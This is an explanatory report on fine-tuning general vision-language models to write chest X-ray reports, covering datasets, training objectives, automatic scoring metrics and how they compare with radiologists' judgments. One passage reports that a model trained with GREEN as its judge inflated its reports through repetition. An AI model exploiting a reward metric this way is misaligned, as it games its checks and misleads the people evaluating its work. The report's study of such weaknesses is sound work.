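# Fine-Tuning General Vision-Language Models to Write Chest X-Ray Reports: What It Gains and Where Radiologists Still Lead

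## Chest X-ray reports, vision-language models and supervised fine-tuning

A chest X-ray, or chest radiograph, is a flat image of the lungs, heart, ribs and large blood vessels. A radiologist reads it and writes a short report, and the treating doctor usually acts on the report rather than the image. *MIMIC-CXR* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2019) describes the chest X-ray as the most common imaging study in the world. Doctors order it to look for heart and lung disease and to check the position of pacemakers, catheters and feeding tubes. Many places have too few radiologists to keep up (Rwanda had 11 for 12 million people in 2015), which explains much of the interest in software that drafts the report from the image.

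Most recent software of this kind is a vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text as input and produces text. General-purpose VLMs, trained on broad web data, write poor chest X-ray reports. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which is further training on X-rays paired with radiologists' reports, raises their scores on the usual metrics considerably. It is harder to say how much closer SFT brings a model to a radiologist, partly because people define that gap differently.

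### What a report contains

Layouts vary. Chambon, Delbrouck and colleagues (2024), in *CheXpert Plus*, found as many as eleven different sections in reports from Stanford. Four of them matter for report-writing models, and a short invented example has them all:

> Indication: 67-year-old woman, short of breath, new central line.
> Comparison: Chest X-ray from yesterday.
> Findings: The tip of the right central line lies in the lower superior vena cava. The heart is mildly enlarged, unchanged. A small left pleural effusion is larger than yesterday. No pneumothorax.
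> Impression: 1. Central line in good position, no pneumothorax. 2. Growing left effusion; suggest repeat film tomorrow.

The Indication gives the reason for the exam, and the Comparison lists the earlier studies that the radiologist looked at. The Findings section describes what is on the image and what the radiologist looked for but did not see, here a pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall, a known complication of placing a central line). The Impression gives the conclusion and any recommendation. It summarizes the findings selectively, leaving out the enlarged heart because nobody needs to act on that today.

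Hospitals differ in how long their reports are and in whether they include both Findings and Impression sections. In the Stanford reports, the Findings average 102 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) and the Impressions 71. *ReXGradient-160K* (Zhang, Acosta and colleagues, 2025) gives averages of about 32 and 11 for reports from three other US health systems. The two teams may have counted tokens differently, but not by enough to explain the gap. Nearly every Stanford report has an Impression, but only a quarter have a separate Findings section. For a large Boston collection, *MIMIC-CXR-JPG* (Johnson, Lungren and colleagues, 2019) gives 82.4% with an Impression, 12.5% with Findings and 5.1% with neither. Since these shares add up to 100%, the 12.5% must be reports with Findings but no Impression.

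### What the radiologist has and the model may lack

The phrases "unchanged" and "larger than yesterday" in the example cannot come from today's image alone. The radiologist in Boston had a brief text on the patient's condition, the reason for the exam and the earlier imaging, and could view old and new images side by side on the workstation. The workstation also lets the reader adjust how pixel values map to greys to bring out detail in dark or bright regions. Models commonly receive a small image with fixed contrast. The JPG version of the Boston images has 256 grey levels, fewer than the original files.

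Studies differ in what they give a model as input. *MAIRA-2* (Bannur, Bouzid and colleagues, 2024) gave its model the current frontal and lateral views, the previous frontal image and its report, and the Indication, Technique and Comparison text. *Reporting Practice Matters* (Jeong, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave nine models only the current exam and its context sections, and left earlier exams to later work.

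A patient's previous report carries a lot of information by itself. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling medical imaging report generation with multimodal reinforcement learning*, tried reusing it unchanged as the new report. For second visits, the copy scored 0.81 on 1/RadCliQ, a composite automatic score on which higher is better. OpenAI's GPT-5, given both the old and new material, scored 0.90.

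A model trained on reports full of phrases like "unchanged" and "compared with the prior study" will also write them when it has no prior study, falsely implying a comparison. The review *Vision-language models for medical report generation and visual question answering* describes a dataset, CXR-PRO, whose makers removed references to earlier exams from the reports for this reason.

### From image to text

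MAIRA-2, a chest X-ray model from Microsoft, is a convenient case for the mechanics because Bannur and colleagues describe each part.

The first component is an image encoder, which cuts a 518 × 518 pixel image into 1,369 patches (37 rows of 37), each 14 × 14 pixels. For each patch it computes a vector, a list of numbers that represents what the patch shows in the context of the patches around it. MAIRA-2's encoder has 87 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and its developers trained it for radiology images. General-purpose VLMs use encoders trained on web images. One well-known example, CLIP, was trained on 400 million image-text pairs.

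A language model cannot use these vectors directly because it only takes vectors of the size and kind it uses for words. A small network, called the projection or adapter, converts the image vectors into that form. In MAIRA-2, this network has four layers and outputs 1,369 "visual tokens", which the language model processes as it does words. The language model's input is a single sequence that consists of an instruction, the visual tokens for each image, the Indication, the earlier report if there is one, and "N/A" where a section is missing.

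The language model uses that sequence to compute the probability of each token in its vocabulary coming next. The program picks a token, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again, until the model produces a token that marks the end. Liu and colleagues always picked the most probable token. A statement in the third sentence of a report therefore depends on the image and on what the model wrote in the first two. The model doesn't determine its findings in a separate step before wording them, unless it has been trained to write out its reasoning first.

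### The training objective

Supervised fine-tuning keeps this machinery and changes the numbers inside it. For each training pair, the model receives the image and context and must predict the radiologist's report y, token by token. The loss, the quantity that training pushes down, is

L = − Σₜ log p(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁, image, context)

where yₜ is the t-th token of the radiologist's report and p is the probability that the model gave it. Take the last sentence of the Findings above. If the model, having reached "No", gives "pneumothorax" a probability of 0.9, that token adds 0.11 to the loss. At 0.1 it would add 2.3, and at 0.01 it would add 4.6. Training computes how each parameter affects the total and nudges all of them in the direction that lowers it, over hundreds of thousands of reports.

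During training, the formula always conditions the model on the radiologist's previous tokens, but in use the model has only its own. The formula also weights every token equally, so a wrong "left" is penalized no more than an unexpected "the", which affects what the model learns to report. An alternative, reinforcement learning (RL), has the model write whole reports and rewards it based on a score for each. Developers often run RL after SFT.

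Liu and colleagues give a typical recipe. They started from Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, an open general-purpose VLM from Alibaba, with images at 512 × 512 pixels. After trying several settings, they chose a learning rate (which sets the size of each weight update) of 5 × 10⁻⁵, batches of 256 examples and three passes through the data. The prompt asked for Findings and Impression when a training report had both sections. They also kept reports with only one of the sections, using a different prompt for them.

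Full fine-tuning changes every parameter in the model. In a January 2026 review, *Recent advances in artificial intelligence for radiology report generation*, Tran, Pal and colleagues rate it highly accurate when there is enough data, but expensive and prone to "catastrophic forgetting", in which the model loses abilities it had before. Some developers compromise by freezing part of the model. Bannur and colleagues, for example, left the image encoder unchanged and trained only the adapter and the language model.

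Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) trains far fewer parameters. Most of a language model's parameters are in large matrices. LoRA freezes each chosen matrix W and learns two thin matrices, B and A, so that the layer computes with W + BA. If W is 4,096 × 4,096, it has 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 16, B is 4,096 × 16 and A is 16 × 4,096, for a total of 131,072 numbers, under 1% of the original. B usually starts at zero, so training begins from the unaltered model. The chosen rank limits the changes LoRA can make to W. Whether this limit worsens results has to be tested in each study. The limit is also one reason why two papers that both report "fine-tuning" the same model may have done different things.

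### The public training sets

Nearly all open work draws on four collections.

| Dataset | Where the X-rays come from | Studies | Images | Patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR | One Boston hospital, 2011–2016 | 227,835 | 377,110 | 65,379 |
| CheXpert Plus | Stanford Hospital | 187,711 | 223,228 | 64,725 |
| ReXGradient-160K | 79 sites in three US health systems | 160,000 | 273,004 | 109,487 |
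| IU X-ray (Open-i) | Two Indiana hospital systems | 3,955 | 7,470 | about 4,000 |

A study is one exam with one report, often with a frontal and a lateral image. *Preparing a collection of radiology examinations for distribution and retrieval* (Demner-Fushman, Kohli and colleagues, 2015) describes the IU X-ray collection of 3,996 reports and 8,121 images. The version in common use is a little smaller, and the table uses the figures from the review *Recent Progress in Deep Learning for Chest X-Ray Report Generation* (2026).

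The datasets differ in their patients, reports and images. MIMIC-CXR covers patients who had a chest X-ray in the emergency department, but it includes all of their chest X-rays over the period, so it also contains ward and intensive-care films. A third of its images are portable ones. In the Stanford set, report-labeling software found a support device in 52% of images and an entirely normal result in only 10%. Few Stanford reports have Findings, so a model trained on them alone learns mostly to write Impressions. ReXGradient-160K has the most hospitals and the shortest reports. GPT-4o split its reports into sections, and its images are a quarter of their original width and height. IU X-ray is too small to teach a large model much, and serves mainly as a test set.

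All four datasets are American and in English. Liu and colleagues trained on all of them together, a total of more than 560,000 studies from over 80 institutions. This is nearly all the public English-language data for this purpose.

### Three starting points

The choice of model to fine-tune matters as much as the data. General-purpose models, such as GPT-5 or Qwen3-VL, have had no dedicated medical training, though their web data surely included some medical text and images. This report is about fine-tuning these models, and surprisingly few published studies start from them. The clearest case is UniRG-CXR, which Liu and colleagues made from Qwen3-VL, but it went through RL after SFT, so its final scores don't measure the effect of SFT alone. Another is NV-Reason, which, according to *Positive-Unlabeled Preference Optimization For Chest X-ray Report Generation* (2026), builds on the earlier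 Qwen2.5-VL and writes out reasoning before the report.

Medically adapted models are general models trained further on many kinds of medical data, such as scans, pathology slides and exam questions. Google's MedGemma appears most often in comparisons, and Lingshu is another example. Because these models have already been trained on a good deal of medical data, the same SFT on chest X-ray reports may add less to them than to general models.

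Purpose-built radiology models start from an X-ray encoder or from chest X-ray tasks. They include MAIRA-2, LLaVA-Rad, CheXagent, RaDialog and Libra, as well as older, much smaller systems such as the baselines that Chambon and colleagues released, which join an image encoder to a two-layer text decoder. Purpose-built models can still include general-purpose parts. MAIRA-2's language half, for example, began as Vicuna 7B, an ordinary chat model. MedVersa is harder to classify because it handles many kinds of medical images, like a medically adapted model, but learned report writing from MIMIC-CXR and competes with the specialised systems.

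The literature leans heavily towards specialised models. *ReXrank* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), a public leaderboard for chest X-ray reports, launched with 16 models. The only general-purpose one was an entry labelled GPT-4V, which ran on a GPT-4o model from May 2024. None of the nine models that Jeong and colleagues compared in 2026 was an unadapted general model. Results for MAIRA-2 or LLaVA-Rad are a fair guide to what radiology data can achieve, but they do not show what the same data would do for Qwen3-VL or GPT-5, which start with a different image encoder and different knowledge.

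### Three meanings of "the gap"

People who ask whether fine-tuning closes "the gap" may have any of three distances in mind, and the answer is different for each.

General-purpose models can overtake specialised medical ones at writing chest X-ray reports, given enough radiology training. In 2024 the specialised models were clearly ahead, and MedVersa consistently beat GPT-4V across several metrics and datasets. Liu and colleagues later trained a general model, UniRG-CXR, on radiology data with supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning. They compared it with other models on IU X-ray, a dataset they had left out of its training. On 1/RadCliQ, where higher is better, UniRG-CXR scored 2.01, the specialised models MedGemma and MedVersa each scored 1.48, and GPT-5 scored 1.12.

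Supervised fine-tuning also brings a model's wording closer to that of the reference report, because it trains the model to assign higher probability to the radiologist's words. The reference report is the radiologist's original, against which automatic scores compare the model's output. But two reports can differ in wording and have the same medical content. Jeong and colleagues had a language model, OpenAI's o3, rewrite reference reports in a different style without altering the clinical message. Thirteen radiologists checked 480 pairs of original and rewritten reports, and in 98.8% of them found no difference that would change the patient's care. The team then scored the nine models again, using the same model outputs. When the rewritten references only condensed the normal findings, Libra fell from first place to second on MIMIC-CXR, and CheXOne, another chest X-ray model, rose from third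 to first. A fine-tuned model that has picked up one hospital's reporting habits can therefore score higher without reading images any better. I expect this explains some part of almost every published gain, though it is hard to tell how large a part from the scores alone.

What matters to patients is how close a model comes to a radiologist's accuracy, and agreement with reference reports is a doubtful measure of that, even for content. Chambon and colleagues used software to assign 14 labels to the Impressions of Stanford reports, then checked the labels against two groups of radiologists. The F1 score (1 is perfect) was 0.93 against radiologists who read the reports, but 0.34 against those who looked only at the images. Evidently, either the reports leave out much of what another radiologist sees on the film, or radiologists read the same film differently. Either way, a model that reproduced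 every reference report perfectly would still disagree with the radiologists who read the images.

Measuring this distance requires radiologists to judge reports against the image, or against a better test such as CT. Liu and colleagues had four radiologists judge reports against the image, using cases from Stanford. The radiologists rated GPT-5's reports 3.77 out of 5 overall, above those of MedVersa (3.56) and MedGemma (3.41), the two models that had beaten GPT-5 on the automatic score for IU X-ray. The Stanford cases were different from those in IU X-ray, the raters agreed with one another only moderately, and GPT-5 scored slightly below both models on factual accuracy alone. Still, the result is fairly direct evidence that a report's closeness to the reference is different from its usefulness to a radiologist. UniRG-CXR scored highest, at 3.92, but the raters still found an average of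 0.88 clinically significant omissions per report. The study cannot measure the distance to a human reader, because the raters were not given any reports written by radiologists.

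## How generated reports are scored, and what each score misses

Having radiologists judge reports against the image is slow and expensive, so most comparisons of models use automatic scores. A program computes each score by comparing the generated report with the reference report, without using the image. Programs differ in what they count as agreement, and some can give the worse report a higher score.

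A small invented case shows how. The radiologist's reference reads:

> Small left apical pneumothorax. No pleural effusion. Heart size normal.

Two models write:

> Report A: No pneumothorax. No pleural effusion. Heart size normal.
>
> Report B: Tiny pneumothorax at the left apex. Pleural spaces and cardiac silhouette unremarkable.

Report A misses the only abnormality, air around the top of the left lung. Report B is correct but words almost everything differently.

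### Scores that compare wording

BLEU, a score from machine translation, measures the share of the generated report's words and word sequences that also occur in the reference. BLEU-2 uses single words and pairs of words. Ignoring punctuation and capitals, seven of Report A's eight words match. Its second "no" doesn't count because the reference contains "no" only once. Six of its seven word pairs match, all except "no pneumothorax". BLEU-2 takes the geometric mean of the two shares, √(7/8 × 6/7) = 0.87. It then multiplies by a penalty, e^(1 − 10/8) = 0.78, because A is shorter than the ten-word reference, giving a score of 0.67.

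Report B shares three of its twelve words with the reference ("pneumothorax", "left" and "pleural") and none of its word pairs, so its geometric mean is zero. Some versions of BLEU add a small constant to avoid zeros, but Report A would still score much higher.

BERTScore compares words by similarity instead of requiring exact matches. A language model turns each word into a vector that depends on the words around it. The program pairs every word with the most similar word in the other report, then averages the similarities in each direction to get precision and recall. The final score is F1, their harmonic mean. Report B would do much better here, since "cardiac" is close to "heart" and "tiny" to "small". But according to the review *Vision–language foundation models for multimodal medical image understanding and report generation*, BERTScore may also reward plausible but wrong statements.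 Report A would probably still score higher than Report B, because nearly all its words have an exact match in the reference.

### Scores that compare clinical content

CheXbert is software that reads a report and marks each of 14 labels, such as pneumothorax, pleural effusion and "no finding", as present, absent, uncertain or not mentioned. CheXbert-F1 compares the labels of the two reports. Tran and colleagues note that some papers use all 14 labels and others only five: atelectasis (partial collapse of lung tissue), cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart), consolidation, oedema and pleural effusion. Pneumothorax is not among the five, so Report A's mistake would not affect the five-label score.

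SembScore also uses CheXbert, but turns each report into a vector and takes the cosine similarity of the two, which is 1 when they point the same way. *Bridging semantics and clinical fidelity* (Alzughaibi, 2026) describes the vector as the 14 labels, while *GREEN* (Ostmeier, Xu and colleagues, 2024) refers to embeddings, the numbers inside CheXbert from which it derives the labels. Two papers that report SembScore may therefore have computed different things.

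If each label is coded as 1 for "present" and 0 for everything else, the reference and Report B each have a single 1, for pneumothorax, so Report B's similarity to the reference is 1. Report A has a 1 only for "no finding", so its similarity is 0. This ranks the two reports correctly, but a report of a large pneumothorax on the right would also score 1, because the labels don't record side or size. All lines and tubes share one label, "support devices", so a breathing tube in a dangerous position gets the same label as one in the correct position.

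RadGraph-F1 keeps more detail. RadGraph is software that turns a report into a graph. The nodes are body parts and observations, and each observation has a tag such as "present" or "absent". The edges are relations between nodes, such as "located at". According to the review *Vision-language models for medical report generation and visual question answering*, RadGraph-F1 is the average of two F1 scores, one for nodes and one for edges. A node matches if its text and tag are the same in the generated and reference reports, and an edge matches if its type and the nodes at both ends are the same.

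By a hand count, which may differ slightly from how the software splits the text, the reference has nine entities and Report A has six. Five match. "Pneumothorax" does not, because it is tagged "absent" in A and "present" in the reference. The entity F1 is 2 × 5 / (6 + 9) = 0.67. The reference has about six relations and A has three, all of which match, so the relation F1 and the average of the two scores are also 0.67. Report B has nine entities, of which three match, for an entity F1 of 0.33. None of its relations match, since "left" now belongs to "apex" instead of "apical". B's RadGraph-F1 is therefore about 0.17, a quarter of A's, although the score was meant to measure clinical content.

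Published values of RadGraph-F1 are low partly for this reason. Alzughaibi ran one purpose-built model, RadVLM, on 3,000 X-rays from the Indiana collection and got a mean of 0.25 for the Findings. He also points out that the extraction software makes mistakes (its F1 on reference reports is about 0.73 to 0.82), so even a faithful report will usually score well below 1. A word-for-word copy would still score 1, since the software would make the same mistakes on both texts, but a good model would normally write a faithful report in different words.

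One study mainly tested whether reports with a higher BERTScore on the Impression also have a higher RadGraph-F1 on the Findings, and found that they do, but only slightly. Its regression estimated that when the Impression scores one standard deviation higher on BERTScore, the Findings score about 0.03 higher on RadGraph-F1.

### RadCliQ

RadCliQ combines four of the scores above: BLEU, BERTScore, SembScore and RadGraph-F1. Its developers had radiologists count errors in a set of reports, then fitted a formula that predicts the count from the automatic scores, so a lower RadCliQ is better. Three of the four components probably favour Report A and only SembScore favours B, so which report scores better depends on the weights. Ostmeier and colleagues criticise RadCliQ because the single number doesn't show which component raised or lowered it.

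ReXrank, the leaderboard from Zhang and colleagues, ranks models by 1/RadCliQ, which widens the gaps between the top models. Converted back to RadCliQ, the IU X-ray scores in the previous section are about 0.89 for GPT-5, 0.68 for MedGemma and MedVersa, and 0.50 for UniRG-CXR. UniRG-CXR's lead over the two medical models is about 1.5 times their lead over GPT-5 on the inverse scale, but slightly smaller than that lead on RadCliQ itself. Jeong and colleagues avoid the inverse because it becomes unstable as RadCliQ approaches zero.

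Developers can also train a model on RadCliQ's components. Liu and colleagues used all four in the reward for the reinforcement learning stage of UniRG-CXR, so part of its lead on 1/RadCliQ comes from this training. But its reports also improved on RaTEScore, another entity-based score, which was not in the reward.

### Language models that count errors

The newer scores have a language model read both reports and list the differences. GREEN, from Ostmeier and colleagues, is the best known. They had GPT-4 annotate the differences in 100,000 pairs of reports, then trained a smaller open model on those annotations so that hospitals could run it without sending out patient data. The model sorts errors into six types:

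- a false finding
- an omitted finding
- a wrong location
- a wrong severity
- a comparison that the reference doesn't contain
- an omitted comparison with an earlier exam

It also separates errors that could alter clinical decisions from those that could not, and only the former count in the formula:

GREEN = matched findings / (matched findings + clinically significant errors)

A report with no matched findings scores 0. Report A has two matched findings and one significant error, so it scores 0.67. Report B has three matched findings and at most a trivial difference between "tiny" and "small", so it scores 1.

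GREEN ranks the two reports correctly, but 0.67 is a high score for a report that misses the only abnormality. Report A scores this well because normal statements count as matches. If the reference and Report A shared three more normal statements, A's score would rise to 5/6, or 0.83, with the pneumothorax still missing. Models can exploit this. Corbière, Machado and colleagues (2026) note in *RadMatch* that when an earlier project, CheXalign, used GREEN as a judge in training, its reports grew up to 2.5 times longer, mostly through repetition.

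CheXprompt uses GPT-4 to count the errors in a report relative to the reference. The count is easy to understand, with one error for Report A and none for Report B. Liu and colleagues found four or more errors in 14.8% of UniRG-CXR's reports, against 32.3% of MedVersa's and 43.5% of MedGemma's. This comparison is tilted in UniRG-CXR's favour because CheXprompt was part of its training reward. When Liu and colleagues removed CheXprompt from the reward but kept RadCliQ's components, the number of errors went up and down without consistently improving, so a better RadCliQ score may not mean fewer errors.

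RadFact, which the MAIRA-2 team introduced, splits the generated and reference reports into single-finding phrases. A language model then checks whether the reference supports each generated phrase, which gives precision, and whether the generated report supports each reference phrase, which gives recall. Two of Report A's three phrases pass in each direction. All of Report B's should pass if the language model accepts "pleural spaces unremarkable" as ruling out an effusion. RadFact doesn't distinguish a missed pneumothorax from a missed old rib fracture.

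CRIMSON, a 2026 score, accounts for the patient's context and weights findings by clinical importance. It excludes normal findings by design, so Report A would get no credit for its two correct normal statements.

| Score | Report A (misses the pneumothorax) | Report B (correct) |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU-2 | 0.67 | 0 |
| RadGraph-F1 | about 0.67 | about 0.17 |
| SembScore, using labels | 0 | 1 |
| GREEN | 0.67 | 1 |
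| RadFact (F1) | 0.67 | 1 |
| CheXprompt, errors (lower is better) | 1 | 0 |

The 0.67 repeats by coincidence because the example is so short. The values for GREEN, RadFact and CheXprompt hold only if the language model judges correctly, which it doesn't always do.

### Agreement with radiologists' error counts

Developers usually justify a score by showing that it agrees with radiologists. They measure agreement with Kendall's τ, which compares how the score and the radiologists order pairs of reports. A τ of 1 means the score and the radiologists order every pair the same way, and 0 means their orderings are unrelated. Ignoring ties, a τ of 0.6 means they agree on 80% of pairs, and 0.1 means 55%.

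The standard test is still the original one, the *Radiology Report Expert Evaluation (ReXVal) Dataset*, which RadCliQ's developers collected. It contains six radiologists' error counts for 200 candidate reports, four for each of 50 Boston studies. In the developers' first analysis in 2022, BERTScore had a τ of 0.50 with these counts, while RadGraph-F1, BLEU and the CheXbert similarity were all around 0.46. A first version of RadCliQ, which combined only BLEU and RadGraph-F1, reached 0.52.

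These results overstate how well the scores perform, especially RadCliQ, which the developers fitted to the same 200 reports they tested it on. For each of the four scores, the developers also picked the training report closest to the reference as the candidate, so the radiologists were comparing one human report with another. Model-written reports may contain different kinds of errors.

Corbière and colleagues compile results for ReXVal and two newer sets. RadEvalExpert, from *RadEval* (2025), has 624 candidates from three report-writing models. RadPref has 200, half from MedGemma and half from a GPT model. In all three sets, radiologists judged the candidates against a reference report. In *A Clinical Evaluation of Conformal Prediction for Chest Radiograph Report Generation* (Kontogeorgis, Krezer and colleagues, 2026), radiologists judged reports against the image instead. That study used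 a different statistic, Spearman's ρ, so the last column is only loosely comparable with the others.

| Score | ReXVal, all errors (τ) | RadEvalExpert, significant errors (τ) | RadPref, significant errors (τ) | Acceptability judged from the image (ρ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.35 | −0.03 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| BERTScore | 0.49 | 0.03 | 0.37 | 0.47 |
| RadGraph-F1 | 0.57 | 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.37 |
| RadCliQ | 0.61 | 0.11 | 0.43 | 0.48 |
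| GREEN | 0.63 | 0.18 | 0.51 | 0.70 |
| RadFact | 0.57 | 0.23 | 0.53 | – |
| CRIMSON | 0.65 | 0.23 | 0.52 | – |

The order of the scores is fairly stable, with word matching at the bottom and language-model judges at the top, but how well they perform varies. On RadEvalExpert, BLEU, BERTScore and RadGraph-F1 were no better than chance at ranking reports by significant errors, and RadCliQ was only slightly better. Part of the drop may come from the test set. It mixes Findings with Impressions, and it has over 450 significant errors across 624 reports, so many reports tie at zero or one, leaving less to rank. But the reports come from real models, and significant errors are the ones that matter to patients.

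A better judge model helps a lot. When Corbière and colleagues simply asked Gemma 4 31B, a recent open model from Google, for the number of significant errors in a report, its answers reached a τ of 0.81 on ReXVal and 0.56 on RadEvalExpert. Their more elaborate score, RadMatch, does about as well. GREEN's weaker results therefore seem partly due to its older and smaller model. It is hard to say how much room for improvement is left, because published figures for agreement among the six ReXVal radiologists range from about 0.5 to 0.8.

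The test by Kontogeorgis and colleagues is the closest to clinical use. They had one model write ten reports for each of 97 studies, and board-certified radiologists judged whether each report was acceptable. GREEN did well, at 0.70. CheXbert-F1, which earlier work had used as a stand-in for acceptability, scored −0.13, with an interval that includes zero. Kontogeorgis and colleagues attribute this partly to the labels, which treat a missed pneumothorax and an invented minor bone change as equally bad, and partly to the references, because a model loses points for correctly reporting something the original radiologist left out.

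These correlations use averages over the ten reports for each study, though, so GREEN's 0.70 measures how well it identifies the X-rays that the model handles well. That is easier than telling a good report from a bad one for the same patient. The 97 studies all came from one public dataset and were the ones the radiologists finished in the time available.

### How the choice of reference changes the result

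Even a score that counted errors perfectly would depend on the reference report. Jeong and colleagues measured how much, using the rewritten references described in the previous section. They identified ways radiologists' reports differ without a change in meaning: templated or free text, all normal findings or only the important ones, each part of the anatomy or the whole organ, and measurements or adjectives, among others. The rewriting model, o3, made up to 12 such changes to each reference, one at a time. A second prompt then checked that the clinical message was the same and the style had changed. If not, o3 tried again, up to five times. Radiologists rated the rewritten version at least as realistic as the original in 92.7% of the pairs they checked.

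The team scored nine models on 13,533 studies from the four public datasets, first against the original Findings and then against the rewritten ones. They measured each shift in a model's average score as a multiple of that score's normal spread across models and datasets. For RadGraph-F1 and RadCliQ, some rewrites moved the average by 1.5 to 2 times that spread. The shifts also varied between models, with an interquartile range, averaged over the rewrites, of 0.74 times the spread for RadGraph-F1, 0.51 for RadCliQ, 0.25 for GREEN and 0.08 for CRIMSON.

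In one of their cases, the model CheXagent missed a stable granuloma (a small, usually harmless scar) in the left lung but got the normal findings right. Its GREEN score against the original reference was 0.833, consistent with five matches and one significant error. The rewritten reference condensed the normal findings into a broader statement, so GREEN's model no longer counted CheXagent's sentences as matches, and the score fell to 0.

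A given reference style benefits some models more than others. MedVersa uses the compound word "cardiomediastinal" in 59.6% of its reports on ReXGradient-160K, while MedGemma uses it in 0.7%. Rewriting the references to merge "heart" and "mediastinum" in this way improved MedVersa's RadCliQ by 0.07 and worsened MedGemma's by 0.13.

Rewriting the reference reports can change how models rank. On MIMIC-CXR, with the original references, Libra was ahead of CheXOne on RadCliQ by a statistically significant margin. Over the 12 rewrites, Libra was significantly behind in six, level in four and ahead in two. Across all four datasets, a typical rewrite reversed the order and changed the result of the significance test in about 7% of the 144 pairwise model comparisons for RadCliQ and 7.6% for RadGraph-F1, but rarely did so for CRIMSON. Rewriting the references in two or three ways at once, which is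 closer to how real reports differ, changed the rankings more.

So most comparisons survive a change of reference, and the exceptions are mainly close ones. A large gain after fine-tuning is fairly safe from this problem, unlike a narrow lead over another model. The exact figures call for caution because one language model wrote all the rewrites, and because the team scored only the Findings, which exaggerates the effect of moving content between Findings and Impression. All nine models had also had radiology training before the test. A general model without that training probably writes in a style further from any hospital's, so the effect on a before-and-after comparison could be larger, but the experiment didn't test this.

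### Scales for human judges

When radiologists do the judging, the result depends on what they had to decide and whether they had the image.

In RADPEER, the peer-review scheme of the American College of Radiology (ACR), a radiologist who is reading a new exam and has earlier images of the same area also grades the earlier report. In ACR's *Radpeer Data Dictionary*, a score of 1 means that the reviewer agrees with the report. A 2 is a miss that a radiologist would not ordinarily be expected to catch, and a 3 is an error on something that a radiologist should get right most of the time. The letter a or b after a 2 or 3 shows whether the discrepancy is unlikely or likely to be clinically significant, so the worst score is 3b.

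Studies of AI reports borrow this scale because it allows for findings that are hard to see, but that also makes it subjective. A small apical pneumothorax can be very faint, so one reviewer might give Report A a 2b and another a 3b. The scale was meant for comparing colleagues, and it may not work well even for that. Godt reported in Health Imaging on a test in which agreement between reviewers was barely above chance (a kappa of 0.11, where 1 is perfect). RADPEER also gives one grade for the whole report, so a report with three serious errors can get the same 3b as a report with one.

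Acceptability scales rate whether a report is good enough to use. In the study by Kontogeorgis and colleagues, radiologists recorded whether each of 12 categories of findings was clinically relevant to the patient and whether the report had it right. A report passes only if every relevant category is correct, so Report B would pass and Report A would fail. By this rule, 39.4% of the model's reports were acceptable, compared with 67 of the 97 original reports by radiologists (69%). Nearly a third of the original reports, which automatic scores use as references, also failed.

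Error counts keep more detail. The usual method follows ReXVal, where radiologists sort each error into one of the six types that GREEN also uses and mark it as significant or insignificant. Report A has one significant omission and Report B has none. The weakest part of this method is judging which errors are significant. In a set of CT reports that Corbière and colleagues prepared, two radiologists agreed much more on the total number of errors (a τ of 0.69) than on the number of significant ones (0.40).

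Error counts also depend on what the report is compared with. In ReXVal, RadEvalExpert and RadPref, radiologists counted differences from a reference report. If the reference left out a finding, they could not count it as an omission when the model missed it, and could count it as a false finding when the model mentioned it. In the study by Liu and colleagues, the four radiologists had the current and previous X-rays and the available context, and counted an omission when a report left out an important finding that was evident on the image. The same report can therefore have different error counts in the two kinds of study. Counts depend on the patients too, since a normal X-ray has no abnormality for a model to miss.

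## The same general model before and after fine-tuning

The effect of fine-tuning is easier to isolate by testing one general model on the same cases before and after training it on radiology reports. Two separate models usually also differ in size, image encoder and prompt, any of which can affect their scores. Few teams have published a before-and-after comparison, and they used small open models of three to eight billion parameters, so the results may not carry over to much larger models such as GPT-5.

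### Qwen3-VL-8B on the Boston reports

Liu and colleagues ran the most direct of these experiments while developing UniRG-CXR. They compared three versions of the model using only MIMIC-CXR, the Boston collection, and had each write both Findings and Impression. One version had three passes of SFT, another had three passes of RL, and the last had the same SFT followed by two passes of RL.

| Version | 1/RadCliQ | RadGraph-F1 | SembScore | BERTScore |
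|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.625 | 0.102 | 0.242 | 0.293 |
| SFT | 0.962 | 0.236 | 0.426 | 0.421 |
| RL alone | 0.950 | 0.198 | 0.435 | 0.437 |
| SFT, then RL | 1.110 | 0.267 | 0.478 | 0.449 |

SFT raised 1/RadCliQ by 54%, and adding RL raised it another 15%. RadGraph-F1 more than doubled with SFT and then rose 13% with RL. The inverse scale stretches differences between good models, which makes the RL step look larger. On RadCliQ itself, where lower is better, the scores are 1.60 for the baseline, 1.04 after SFT and 0.90 after both, so SFT accounts for about 80% of the total improvement.

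The paper never defines "baseline", but it is almost certainly Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct without any radiology training, since UniRG-CXR starts from that model. *Enhancing Visual Reasoning in Chest X-Ray Report Generation Using Reinforcement Learning* (Musinguzi, Katumba and Mitra, 2026) gives some support for this reading. It tested untuned Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct on MIMIC-CXR and got a RadGraph-F1 of 0.108, close to the baseline's 0.102. This evidence is limited because its BERTScore for the same model was 0.42, compared with 0.29 for the baseline, so the two teams evidently scored differently. If the baseline did have some radiology training, the gain from SFT on a truly untuned model would probably be larger than 54%.

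SFT alone and RL alone reached nearly the same 1/RadCliQ. RL scored slightly higher on BERTScore and SembScore, and SFT scored much higher on RadGraph-F1. Liu and colleagues think SFT led there because RadGraph is sensitive to exact wording, which next-word training teaches directly. If so, part of the doubling in RadGraph-F1 comes from improved phrasing.

The experiment has other limits. The combined version was trained for five passes and the others for three, and no run used five passes of SFT, so some of the 15% may come from extra training. The RL reward also included the scores in the table. The training and test reports came from the same hospital, where learning that hospital's habits helps most.

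### The same model, stage by stage

Musinguzi and colleagues also started from Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct and published a score after every stage of training. They first fine-tuned it for two passes on 120,000 Boston image-report pairs, after removing references to earlier exams from the reports. They then fine-tuned it on 13,000 examples in which the model had to name each region of the chest, give the coordinates of a box around it and state the finding there before writing the report. Finally, they trained it with RL on 74,000 examples, rewarding correct boxes and correct regional findings.

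| Stage | BLEU-2 | BERTScore | RadGraph-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 0.044 | 0.420 | 0.108 |
| SFT on reports | 0.220 | 0.520 | 0.169 |
| SFT on region-by-region reasoning | 0.149 | 0.542 | 0.204 |
| RL | 0.234 | 0.563 | 0.279 |

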